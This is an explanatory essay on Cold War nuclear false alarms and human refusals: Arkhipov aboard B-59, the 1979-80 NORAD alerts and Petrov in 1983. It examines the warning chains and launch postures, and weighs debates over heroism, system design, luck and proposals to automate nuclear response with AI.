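# Human refusals in nuclear false alarms and crises

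## How a missile warning could lead to a nuclear launch

Several times during the Cold War, someone in the American or Soviet armed forces judged a warning of nuclear attack to be false, or held back from a step that could have led to the use of nuclear weapons. Writers on nuclear risk often cite these refusals as proof that human judgment prevented a nuclear war. In the best-known account of the B-59 incident in October 1962, the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov refused to let the submarine's captain fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships near Cuba. In 1979 and 1980, American duty officers discovered that reports of a Soviet missile attack were computer errors. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that they made one of these discoveries a minute before the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, planned to call President Jimmy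 Carter and recommend nuclear retaliation. In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a Soviet satellite alarm, and according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), "only a doubting overnight officer stopped the Soviets from launching retaliatory nuclear missiles."

In each of these popular versions, which are still to be tested, one person alone prevents a nuclear war. Whether anyone was really in that position depends on how many people had to pass on a warning before it could lead to a launch, and on what each government planned to do once it believed the warning.

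### The sensors

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written for the Senate Armed Services Committee after a series of false alarms, describes the American warning system of 1980. Satellites with infrared sensors first detected the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and the system compared it with the heat signatures of known Soviet missiles. Radars on the ground then tracked the missile. PAVE PAWS, which covered the east and west coasts, would detect missiles from submarines within minutes, and the older Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) would detect missiles from Soviet territory several minutes later.

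This arrangement is called dual phenomenology. It confirms a launch with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, because each kind is prone to different errors. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) includes a 1960 episode in which a BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. An infrared satellite would not have supported that report, because the moon has no rocket motor, but the United States had no such satellite on watch at the time. Infrared sensors, in turn, react to various natural phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground. A satellite sensitive enough to catch every launch also reports many things that are not launches, and Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem".

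In a study collected by the National Security Archive (2019), analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas called the chance of matching false alarms from two different systems "infinitesimal". That is plausible for the sensors, but a fault in the computers or communication lines between the sensors and the officers could show the officers missiles that no sensor had detected. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that ran the warning centre in Colorado, told Hart and Goldwater that its equipment might transmit such false information two or three times a year.

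The protection against such faults came from sending some warning data by two routes. Four command posts received warning data: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its backup in Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS fed all four directly, and NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis. A duty officer at SAC could therefore compare two separate displays of a submarine attack. Data from the other sensors, including BMEWS, went only to NORAD, so the other posts had to rely on what NORAD sent them.

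### The minutes available

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), launched from land, took about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) could arrive much sooner if the submarine was near the target country's coast.

Warning time is shorter than flight time and varies with the sensor. The National Security Archive gives 25 to 30 minutes for satellites, about 15 for the BMEWS radars, and three to seven for an early radar network that watched for submarine launches. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2024) show that in 1977 the deputy secretary of defense told President Carter to expect 17 minutes of warning for an ICBM attack and a little over five for an attack by submarine-launched missiles.

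The president did not get all of that. Officers first had to assess the warning and brief him, and afterwards the order had to reach the missiles. A 1975 study by the RAND Corporation estimated that Minuteman ICBMs would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. Subtract that from 17 and ten minutes remain for confirming the attack, assembling the advisers, explaining the options and choosing one. Subtract it from five and nothing remains. (Soviet submarine missiles of the period were too inaccurate to threaten the silos, but they could destroy radars and command posts.)

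Published estimates of how long the president would have to decide differ. Brzezinski believed in 1979 that it was three to seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service (2024), the research arm of Congress, says less than ten, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risk, says at most twelve. None of these would be enough time to investigate the computers.

Bombers on the ground had to get away before warheads landed on their bases, so SAC could order crews to their aircraft and have them start the engines on its own authority. These survivability measures protect forces from a possible attack without committing them to a strike. Hart and Goldwater stressed that senior civilian and military leaders would still have to make many more decisions before bombers were sent to attack. The measures can nevertheless look alarming from outside, and popular accounts often count them as steps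 toward war.

### The three American conferences

When a sensor signaled a possible threat, the command posts began a telephone conference. These conferences had three levels, and each brought in more senior people.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Held from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Judge whether a detection threatened North America | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
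| Threat assessment | More senior commanders, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Establish the nature of the threat and start survivability measures | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the President | Decide how to respond | None |

Hart and Goldwater's counts average roughly seven routine conferences a day over those eighteen months, so sorting out odd signals was daily work. NORAD's commander decided whether to end a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference followed only if the commander saw a possible threat. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described this second conference to Carter as "one level below the Missile Attack Conference" in a memorandum that Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded to the White House leadership. By October 1980, no real warning had ever reached the top level.

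On 6 October 1977 Carter became the first president to take part in a simulated missile attack conference. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, later told the National Security Archive that more than 20 people were on the line and that Carter asked how he could take advice from people when he did not know who they were. One attempted drill had failed because the defense secretary could not get all the commanders onto the secure circuit. In another, the duty officer forgot to call the White House switchboard, and Brzezinski missed the exercise. These problems make it seem unlikely that a false alarm would have led smoothly to a launch unless one person stopped it, but they also leave doubt that ten minutes would have been enough to find the error.

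The president stood at the end of the American chain. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) attributes "sole decision-making authority" to the president and adds that a president can always decline to use nuclear weapons and keep gathering information. However, Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of the system, found that during the Cold War some top commanders held advance instructions that let them act without the president in certain conditions, though only after confirmation of an attack. The officers who watched the warning displays had no power to act without the president.

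### The Soviet chain

A Soviet satellite alarm began at Serpukhov-15, a command centre in the Kaluga region. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Early warning*, data went from there to another centre at Solnechnogorsk. In an October 2022 post for the project, Pavel Podvig, the physicist who runs it, counted at least three layers above the satellite centre: the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff.

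The computers graded each alarm by size, from a single target to a massive launch. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) suggests that the most serious alarms may have gone straight to the General Staff, with the lower centres' evaluation following later. If so, an officer at the satellite centre could have contradicted such an alarm but could not have kept it from his superiors.

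Once the General Staff had validated an alarm, its duty officer would set up a call between the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig considers it almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone. If the people on the call agreed, they would issue a preliminary command. In peacetime the Soviet forces were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order, and the preliminary command connected the channels needed to send one later. It also allowed a reserve command post to order retaliation if the post detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's main post.

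Podvig cautions that almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist, and his account of the procedure relies on interviews, memoirs and the work of Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet command-and-control specialist. The outline is probably sound, but exactly who had to be on the call is unknown.

### Launch postures

Once leaders believed a warning, the next step depended on their country's launch posture. Launch on warning means firing missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has exploded. Launch under attack means firing while an attack is in progress. A second strike means absorbing the attack, which planners often call "riding it out," and then retaliating with the surviving forces.

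Sources use the term "launch under attack" differently. According to the National Security Archive, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave it the same definition as launch on warning: a launch after an attack is detected but before the first warhead arrives. In Podvig's account of Soviet plans, launch under attack came after the first detonations but before the attack was over. *Stabilizing Decisions* (Dvorkin 2015) lists the Cold War options as first strike, launch-on-warning strike and retaliatory strike, with no separate entry for launch under attack.

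Under launch on warning, leaders may fire in response to a false alarm if every screen shows a massive attack and every officer believes it. If they instead wait for explosions before launching, they will discover the error within half an hour, because no warheads will arrive.

American crews trained for launch on warning. Blair recalled practising it "a hundred times" between 1972 and 1974, and by the end of the decade the war plan included it as an option, though never as a requirement. President Ronald Reagan signed a directive stating that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners uncertain about what it would do. Some insiders thought even having the option was reckless. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, argued in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles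 were under attack.

Accounts differ on whether the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes the launch-on-warning strike as the main Soviet option and says the launch order would follow a "missile attack" signal confirmed by radar. In later work, however, Podvig cites a Soviet note, translated by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), under which the order could be given "only after first nuclear explosions" on Soviet territory. The two accounts may differ partly because of translation, since he now renders the Russian term *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as launch under attack. Geography supports the later account, because the Soviet Union had no far-forward radars and its leaders would have had very little time to act on a confirmed warning. Blair, however, argued that launch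 on warning became central to Soviet strategy once the warning systems improved. The importance of Petrov's report depends largely on which view is correct for 1983.

### Four acts that pass for refusals

A refusal is a person's decision not to endorse, pass on or carry out a step toward nuclear use that the procedure or situation encouraged. This definition covers very different acts, though the famous stories tend to treat them as the same.

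An officer who judges an alarm false is often just doing the job. In Podvig's account, Petrov looked for visual confirmation of the launch, concluded that the alarm was false and reported his assessment to the next command centre. Inter Press Service says he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, which recasts his report as withholding information.

An officer may also decline to escalate an alert. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), written to Brzezinski the same day, describes a well-documented but little-known case. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have begun a further call, code-named NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.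 The officer considered making the call but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected a piece of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. By Odom's account, the officer did not take a step that the procedure required, so this was a full refusal, although nobody had asked for a launch. Odom, who was on the line, found it "very chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

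Someone who tries to dissuade a superior has no power to decide and succeeds only if the superior listens. Many retellings of what Arkhipov did aboard B-59 describe this kind of persuasion, while others describe a formal veto.

Neither Petrov nor the American duty officers of 1979 and 1980 disobeyed a launch order, because none of them received one. The American alarms never escalated to a missile attack conference.

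The officers arguing aboard a submarine out of contact with Moscow had the weapon with them. Officers in a warning centre had no missiles to fire, and they could consult other sensors and had superiors who would check their work. Soviet naval crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes once the weapons were aboard. Podvig notes that an order to use nuclear weapons had to carry authorization codes, but that the weapons of those years had no blocking devices, so preventing an unauthorized shot depended more on discipline than on hardware. (American hardware was not always better. In October 1962 the Air Force assured President John F. Kennedy that its first Minuteman missiles in Montana would take hours to launch, when their crews could have launched them at once.) Several command centres and the Soviet leadership could still catch a mistaken report from Serpukhov-15, whereas the check on a submarine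 captain's mistaken decision was the other officers on board.

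## Four views of what the refusals show

People who agree on most of the facts draw different lessons from these episodes. Some writers credit particular officers with preventing a nuclear war. Defense officials have mostly credited the whole chain of people and sensors, in which nobody's decision was final. Scholars of accidents suspect that both groups are mistaking luck for good design. A few strategists think people are too slow for the task and would give machines more of the work.

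### One person made the difference

American, Soviet and Cuban officials heard the story of B-59 in public at a conference in Havana in October 2002, forty years after the missile crisis. Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, summarized it there by saying, "The sound bite here is that a guy named Arkhipov saved the world," according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

That is literally true only if the submarine was about to fire when Arkhipov objected and a shot was likely to start a general nuclear war. *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, a press report from the conference, supports the first condition with the account of Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, in which three officers had to approve, two wanted to shoot and the third said no. On the second condition, Krulwich (2016) argues in *You (and almost everyone you know)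 owe your life to this man* that the Americans would probably have answered with nuclear depth charges, and that neither side could then have been sure of stopping.

Krulwich is most persuasive on the role of character. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, and Arkhipov were in the same overheated boat, heard the same explosions, and had no word from Moscow. Savitsky thought the war might have started, while Arkhipov thought the Americans were signaling the submarine to surface. No sensor or procedure explains the difference, so Krulwich attributes it to temperament. He concedes that the exact details are controversial.

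Arms-control groups tell Petrov's story in much the same way. In NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, he has a gut feeling that something is wrong and pauses "despite protocol and pressure to act quickly". Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) draws the lesson that human survival may depend on how individuals handle mistakes and miscalculations. That lesson leads easily to the view that a person must keep the final say, because a person, unlike a machine, can notice when a rule does not fit the situation. Pavel Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) quotes Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, as saying that artificial intelligence should not be "making the decisions about how and when a nuclear weapon is used".

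Even if the Arkhipov story is entirely true, however, it may not be reassuring. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Bruce Blair rejects the idea that officers would protect the world by disobeying a reckless president. He says that treating disobedience as the major safeguard "is not reassuring". Blair was discussing a real order rather than a false alarm, but his objection applies to both, because nobody can train for or test a safeguard that works only when someone breaks the rules. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association seems to agree. In *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, Kimball (2019) retells the Petrov story and then asks every nuclear-armed state to rule out nuclear use until it has confirmed a nuclear explosion on its own soil, a policy that would reduce the need for officers to act as Petrov did.

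### The system contained the errors

Harold Brown explained the June 1980 alarms to President Carter in a memo that TIME later excerpted. He admitted that the automated parts of the warning system might mislead from time to time, but told Carter there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer data. He relied on what he called "human safeguards", meaning the people who read the displays and could see that the sensors showed nothing, and he did not single out any one of them for credit. That same month, according to a document in the National Security Archive collection, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie assured the Soviet ambassador that the "interposition of human judgment" had removed any danger of war.

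Senators Hart and Goldwater reached the same verdict after an investigation in which Hart visited the Pentagon and NORAD command posts and committee staff visited SAC's. They denied that the United States had come anywhere near starting a nuclear war. They thought "the total system worked properly" because people caught the electronic failure. They expected more false alerts and were content to rely on "the collective judgment of the people manning the system".

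Brown and the senators trusted people as much as Krulwich does, but they differ from him about whether any one person was indispensable. In June 1980, officers at all four command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and officers at different posts were seeing different numbers. If one officer had missed these signs, several others would probably have noticed them.

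The defense consultant Peter Huessy uses the Senate report to dispute later claims of a near miss, especially those of former defense secretary William Perry. *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* calls such claims "greatly exaggerated" and stresses that no missile attack conference has ever met. Huessy adds that the United States requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, and that enough of its forces would survive for it to wait before responding. Huessy advocates for the land-based missiles that Perry wants to retire, and he overstates the evidence. He writes that no "threat conference" has ever been convened, but Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months. It is also hard to see why the war plan included launch on warning as an option if American forces could always wait.

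Podvig, a more independent witness, only partly agrees. He thinks Petrov did the right thing and deserves praise. But he also thinks that someone higher up would have recognized the alarm as false, and that Soviet leaders would in any case have waited for nuclear explosions before launching.

Podvig, though, is much less impressed by the American response than the senators were. According to a NORAD chronology, NORAD had assessed the 3 June warning as false by 2:40 a.m. Nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer still raised the call to a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The senators said the higher conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous", because nobody asked why the officers could not have ended it much earlier. The operators could see that the satellites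 and radars showed no attack, yet they gave great weight to a display of random numbers. He concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything".

Hart and Goldwater report a detail that supports him. Until June 1980, the duty officer at SAC had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, so that first step did not require human judgment. SAC then told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors under most conditions. The evidence from 1980 shows that the layers stopped the false alarms some way short of a launch. It cannot support Brown's "no chance", which covers every future malfunction, including one during a crisis.

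### The outcome owed much to luck

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested that kind of confidence in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by comparing two competing theories about organizations that handle hazardous technology. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes his definitions. Under high reliability theory, "extremely safe operations are possible, even with extremely hazardous technologies", if the organization is well designed and well managed. Under normal accidents theory, "serious accidents with complex high technology systems are inevitable".

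The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed the theory, called such accidents "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent. The system's parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and they are so tightly connected that trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Sagan found an example from 28 October 1962, at the height of the missile crisis. An American radar crew was running a test tape that simulated a missile attack just as a real satellite appeared near Cuba. Each event was harmless alone, but the satellite seemed to confirm the simulated attack, and no checklist covered the combination. Officers recognized the mistake only after no explosion followed.

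The June 1980 alarms had a similar origin. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The chip could not have caused the alarms this way without the precaution of sending filler messages.

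According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan accuses officials of blaming a 46-cent chip or a wrong tape for organizational failures. The November 1979 alarm fits this charge well. Test software simulating a Soviet attack had leaked into NORAD's live warning display. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request was turned down for lack of funds. In March 1980 its commander assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. Three more false alerts followed within three months, from a different cause. Normal accident theory predicts this pattern, because fixing one fault does not prevent the next unforeseen combination of failures.

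Sagan also argues that the same errors could have had much worse results if, for example, the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or political tensions had been higher. An overlap with a missile launch was plausible. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, a Soviet training exercise launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, and the apparent path of one was unusual enough to cause a threat assessment conference. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives low tension between the superpowers in November 1979 as one reason officers doubted the warning from the start. The officers had no control over that tension, so to that extent they were lucky.

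Blair focuses more on the rules than on the organization. For much of the Cold War, American procedures called for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened. Blair argued that this safeguard weakened once planners added a launch-under-attack option in the late 1970s. Leaders who must act before an explosion may not find out that an alarm is false, as they would if they waited, so a long record of harmless alarms under the older rules is weak evidence of safety under the newer ones. Blair (2014) calls launch on warning an "accident-prone policy" and says that the Soviets copied it from the Americans, which Podvig disputes.

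*Machine Failing* (2024) criticizes research on military accidents for being stuck between Sagan's two theories since the 1990s and neglecting how armed forces buy and develop software. It argues that poor choices at that stage "set end-users up to fail". The Senate report offers some support. Hart and Goldwater complained that the military bought missile-warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers, and that a system conceived in 1968 had come into service only in 1979. If the paper is right, some of the most important decisions were made years before any duty officer saw a false warning.

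Kimball says "we were lucky". The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas warns that scholars and officials who mistake luck for control become overconfident that they could manage the next nuclear crisis. UNIDIR illustrates the point with a Thanksgiving turkey, which has the most evidence that the farmer means it well on the morning he slaughters it. Decades without a nuclear attack are similarly poor evidence that one won't happen.

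A weakness of the argument is that each side can fit the record to its theory, because no accidental nuclear war has ever occurred. Sagan's side counts a false alarm that ends well as a near miss, while Brown's side counts it as a successful catch. It is more useful to ask how many independent checks were left in each case when the error was discovered, because if there were many, avoiding war took little luck.

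### People are the weak point

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles are reducing the time available to a president, perhaps to six minutes at most. They fear "confusion and paralysis" in a damaged command system. One of their proposals is an artificial intelligence (AI) system with predetermined responses. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and the system would detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. This goes further than the Soviet Perimeter system, which was meant for the exceptional case in which the leadership could no longer command its forces.

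They are more hesitant than their title suggests. They also consider pre-emptive attack, putting an adversary under the same time pressure, and building forces better able to survive a first strike. They call AI "no panacea" and admit that it cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program learns Go. Their main concern is that neither the current modernization plan nor its critics address the shrinking time to respond.

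Petrov worried about helping to start a war over an attack that was not happening, whereas they worry that nobody will respond to a real one. Hart and Goldwater briefly raised a similar question in 1980, when they wondered whether controllers who were busy hunting for the source of stray data could have coped if a genuine attack had followed. But a system designed only to prevent hesitation could make false alarms more dangerous. Another argument for automation is deterrence, since an enemy cannot hope that a machine will hesitate. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) found some experimental support for this argument but does not recommend building such systems.

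The case for automation is stronger where machines would only improve the warning. Schwartz and Horowitz cite scholars who expect AI to detect attacks more accurately and sooner, which would give leaders more time to think. History offers these scholars some help. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reviews four false alarms and finds that in three of them, officials decided not to respond after satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. On this reading, better sensors did much of the work for which people later received the credit. (A poor satellite system caused the fourth alarm.)

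Critics attacked the proposal almost at once. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarized it as giving AI "control over the launch button". O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, answered it in more detail. He argued that Lowther and McGiffin misjudged the threat, because hypersonic glide vehicles are slower than ordinary ballistic missiles over long distances and would give leaders more time. He also argued that the United States could gain time more cheaply, for instance by restoring mid-air refueling to the president's aircraft.

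O'Brien's main objection is that the data would be unreliable. In Go, both players can see every stone, but in a nuclear crisis an enemy will feed false information to the sensors and then attack them. He doubted that a machine would cope better than people, because automated systems often failed even on clear data. That last point is weaker now than in 2019, but a more capable system can still reach the wrong answer from corrupted inputs.

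He does want automation for analysis. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a nuclear storage site on the Kola Peninsula, and others of it unloading in Cuba. Analysts connected the two only in January 1963, months after American commanders had been planning to invade the island. Software that connected them in time would have been valuable without needing any authority to launch.

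The Soviet Union had already tried something like the automated warning that some of these writers want. According to Podvig, the designers of its early-warning satellites were particularly proud that computers rather than people assessed the signals. In September 1983, those computers falsely reported a launch.

### What the disagreement turns on

What the refusals show depends largely on what each person did. Petrov overrode the system if he concealed an alarm from Moscow, but he was part of it if he gave his superiors an honest assessment, as Podvig believes. If three officers had to agree, as one version has it, Arkhipov's refusal was decisive, but it was also a formal safeguard working as intended. He looks more like a lone hero if no such rule existed and he simply persuaded the captain.

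People also disagree about what would have happened without the refusals. In June 1980, an officer who believed the display would still have faced sensors that showed no attack, doubtful colleagues at other posts and a president who had not yet been called. Aboard B-59, there were far fewer checks to stop a bad decision from leading to an explosion. It is therefore consistent to think that Arkhipov may have mattered enormously even if no single American duty officer did.

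It is harder to know whether these cases are typical. Survivorship bias skews the record toward people who judged correctly, because a fatal misjudgment might have left nobody to write about it. Some decisions were unimpressive even in the alarms that ended well. SAC's duty controllers sent crews to their bombers on 3 June 1980 and again on 6 June, when they already had good reason to distrust the display.

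A correct answer can also come from reasoning that would fail in other cases. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. That was sensible, but an officer who relied on it in November 1979, when the number of missiles reported to Brzezinski grew to 2,200, would have had to conclude that the attack was real.

The officers in 1980 could check the display against raw sensor data and telephone NORAD. Podvig asks what would happen if the display instead showed a situation assessment produced by a sophisticated AI. The officer could still telephone NORAD, but the people there might not know how the system had reached its conclusion either.

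## Vasily Arkhipov and the submarine B-59, October 1962

The B-59 incident is the hardest of the famous cases to check. American documents show where the submarine was and when it surfaced, but everything known about what its officers said to each other comes from a few men's memories, and the story stayed secret until 1995.

### The hunt for the submarine

In the early hours of 1 October 1962, four diesel submarines left the Kola Bay in northern Russia for Mariel in Cuba, where the Soviet Navy wanted a base. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them with a nuclear warhead. Komarov (2022), in *Подводники в Карибском кризисе* ("Submariners in the Caribbean Crisis"), quotes a memorandum of 25 September in which two senior officers told the Soviet leadership that the brigade would take four atomic torpedoes with a range of 19 kilometres. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters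 During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, put each warhead at 15 kilotons, about the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A passage from the historian Serhii Plokhy's book, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Folly* (2021), puts it at 10 kilotons. The Americans who hunted the submarines did not know about these weapons.

A diesel submarine runs on batteries underwater and must surface, or raise an air tube called a snorkel, to recharge them. These boats were designed for cold seas. Warm water cooled the batteries poorly and slowed charging, which kept the boats exposed for longer (Drent 2003, *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*). Inside, the temperature reached 45 to 50°C, and more than 60°C near the engines. Each man got about a cup of fresh water a day.

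Contact with Moscow was poor. The Navy broadcast to the submarines at midnight Moscow time, which was four in the afternoon near Cuba, so a captain had to raise his antenna in daylight to listen. At least one crew asked for a later broadcast, without success. The officers followed the crisis mainly through American public radio. Arkhipov later recalled that they knew the situation was tense but didn't learn how close war had been until they got home, when an admiral told them, "We did not even expect you to come back alive."

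Under a US Navy procedure, ships or aircraft would drop four or five small explosive charges to signal an unidentified submarine to surface heading east. Washington sent these instructions to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but it is unclear whether they reached B-59. Drent, drawing on a book by the retired US Navy captain Peter Huchthausen, says that Moscow relayed them on 25 October and that B-59's captain, Savitsky, had received them. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the submarine commanders said in interviews that they never got the message. Savitsky had died before the interviews, so their denial does not settle what he knew.

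Even a captain who knew the code might have doubted it. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, said in 2002 that his crew resented being limited to practice charges. According to a news article on the National Security Archive's website, they packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins down until the cardboard fell apart and the grenades went off beside the submarine's hull.

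On 27 October, aircraft from the carrier *Randolph* closed in on B-59. At about nine in the morning, one of their crews saw the submarine on the surface, and it dived. Helicopters and three destroyers joined the hunt that afternoon, about when Moscow's broadcast was due. According to Komarov's chronology, B-59 surfaced at 20:50. It had therefore been under for roughly twelve hours, well short of the two days in some popular accounts, and had raised its snorkel at least once in that time.

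### Orlov's version and Ketov's

Vadim Orlov, then 25, led a team of nine radio-intercept specialists who had joined the submarine for the voyage. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he says the crisis occurred while the submarine was underwater. The batteries were nearly flat, only the emergency lights worked, and men on duty were fainting one after another. After about four hours of explosions, there was one that seemed much stronger than the rest. Savitsky, who had failed to reach the General Staff by radio, lost his temper. He summoned the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to prepare it for battle, shouting that war might already have started and that they would sink the Americans and die. He then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

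Ryurik Ketov, who commanded B-4, another of the four submarines, gave a different account to Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive in July 2012. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Ketov said the crisis began after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, Savitsky climbed the conning tower with Arkhipov and found aircraft roaring overhead with searchlights and guns. He decided the war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down.

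Arkhipov plays a different part in each account. Orlov names him as one of two officers Savitsky consulted, but does not say that Arkhipov objected to anything, and credits Savitsky himself with regaining control. In Ketov's version Arkhipov is decisive, mainly because he noticed something that Savitsky, already on his way down, had missed, though a blocked stairway also helped. This weakens Krulwich's argument that only temperament can explain the difference between the two men.

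### Where each witness was

| Witness | Position on 27 October | When the account emerged | What he reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Aboard B-59, not on the tower | 1995, and in a book in 2002 | An order to ready the torpedo while submerged |
| Arkhipov | On the tower | 1997 | A blinded captain who could not give orders |
| Ketov | Commanding B-4 | 2012 interview | An order after surfacing, which never reached the torpedo officer |
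| Leonenko and Mikhailov | Aboard B-59, not on the tower | After Orlov's | One order while submerged and another after surfacing |

The earliest document is a draft report that the submarine commanders wrote in December 1962, before they briefed the Soviet leadership in Moscow. It does not mention any incident aboard B-59. The National Security Archive thinks that Arkhipov probably drafted it and infers that the commanders meant to keep the matter secret. They had good reason to, since a captain who had readied a nuclear torpedo without permission could expect severe punishment. However, the report would also mention no incident if none had happened. The commanders did claim that an American torpedo had narrowly missed another boat, B-36, so they were willing to report a dangerous incident when the Americans were to blame.

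In 1995 the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi published Orlov's story in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*. Arkhipov responded two years later at a conference in Moscow, in the only public statement he is known to have made about the incident. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he called the article part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. He said the submarine had not used its weapons because an aircraft's searchlights had blinded the men on the bridge a second or more before the plane opened fire. Savitsky "physically could not give any orders", and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat. If the captain had dived on instinct after the first burst, Arkhipov said, nobody below would have asked whether the plane had been aiming at them.

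Arkhipov said nothing about his own role and mentioned the nuclear torpedo only when repeating the article's headline. The National Security Archive reads the talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the weapon. That reading goes too far if it includes the order itself, because in Arkhipov's account the captain gave no order. But Arkhipov was the only witness who had stood on the tower, and like Ketov, he placed the most dangerous moment there, after the boat had surfaced. He was also trying to defend the Navy's reputation, so he had little reason to invent a scene in which a captain nearly went to war by reflex, and an obvious reason to leave out an unauthorized order.

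More accounts appeared after Arkhipov's death in 1998. Cole (2001), in *Submarines*, noted that the retired admiral Vitaly Agafonov had confirmed that each boat carried a nuclear torpedo. Mozgovoi's book came out in 2002, and Orlov told his story at the Havana conference in October of that year. Burr and Blanton, who published the American records the same month, called Orlov's description of the order controversial and reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given it. If Ketov was one of the doubters, he had changed his mind by 2012.

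How far to trust each man's account depends more on how close he was to the events than on his rank. Ketov knew both officers and understood how such a submarine worked, but he was on a different boat and can only have repeated what others told him. Orlov was aboard, but he does not say where he was standing when he heard Savitsky shout, and he was quoting the outburst more than thirty years later. Drent warns that Mozgovoi's and Huchthausen's books both contain some *vranyo*, a Russian tradition of tall tales. He thinks this is because the books rely on old memories.

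The strongest testimony that Savitsky gave an order comes from Anatoly Leonenko, who was in charge of the torpedo launchers, and Viktor Mikhailov, the navigator. Peace News and Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* both summarize their recollections from Plokhy's book. In this account, Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo while the submarine was submerged, then changed his mind and surfaced. He gave the order again when an American aircraft appeared to attack, and Arkhipov stopped him again. Orlov and Ketov could then both be right, each having described part of what happened.

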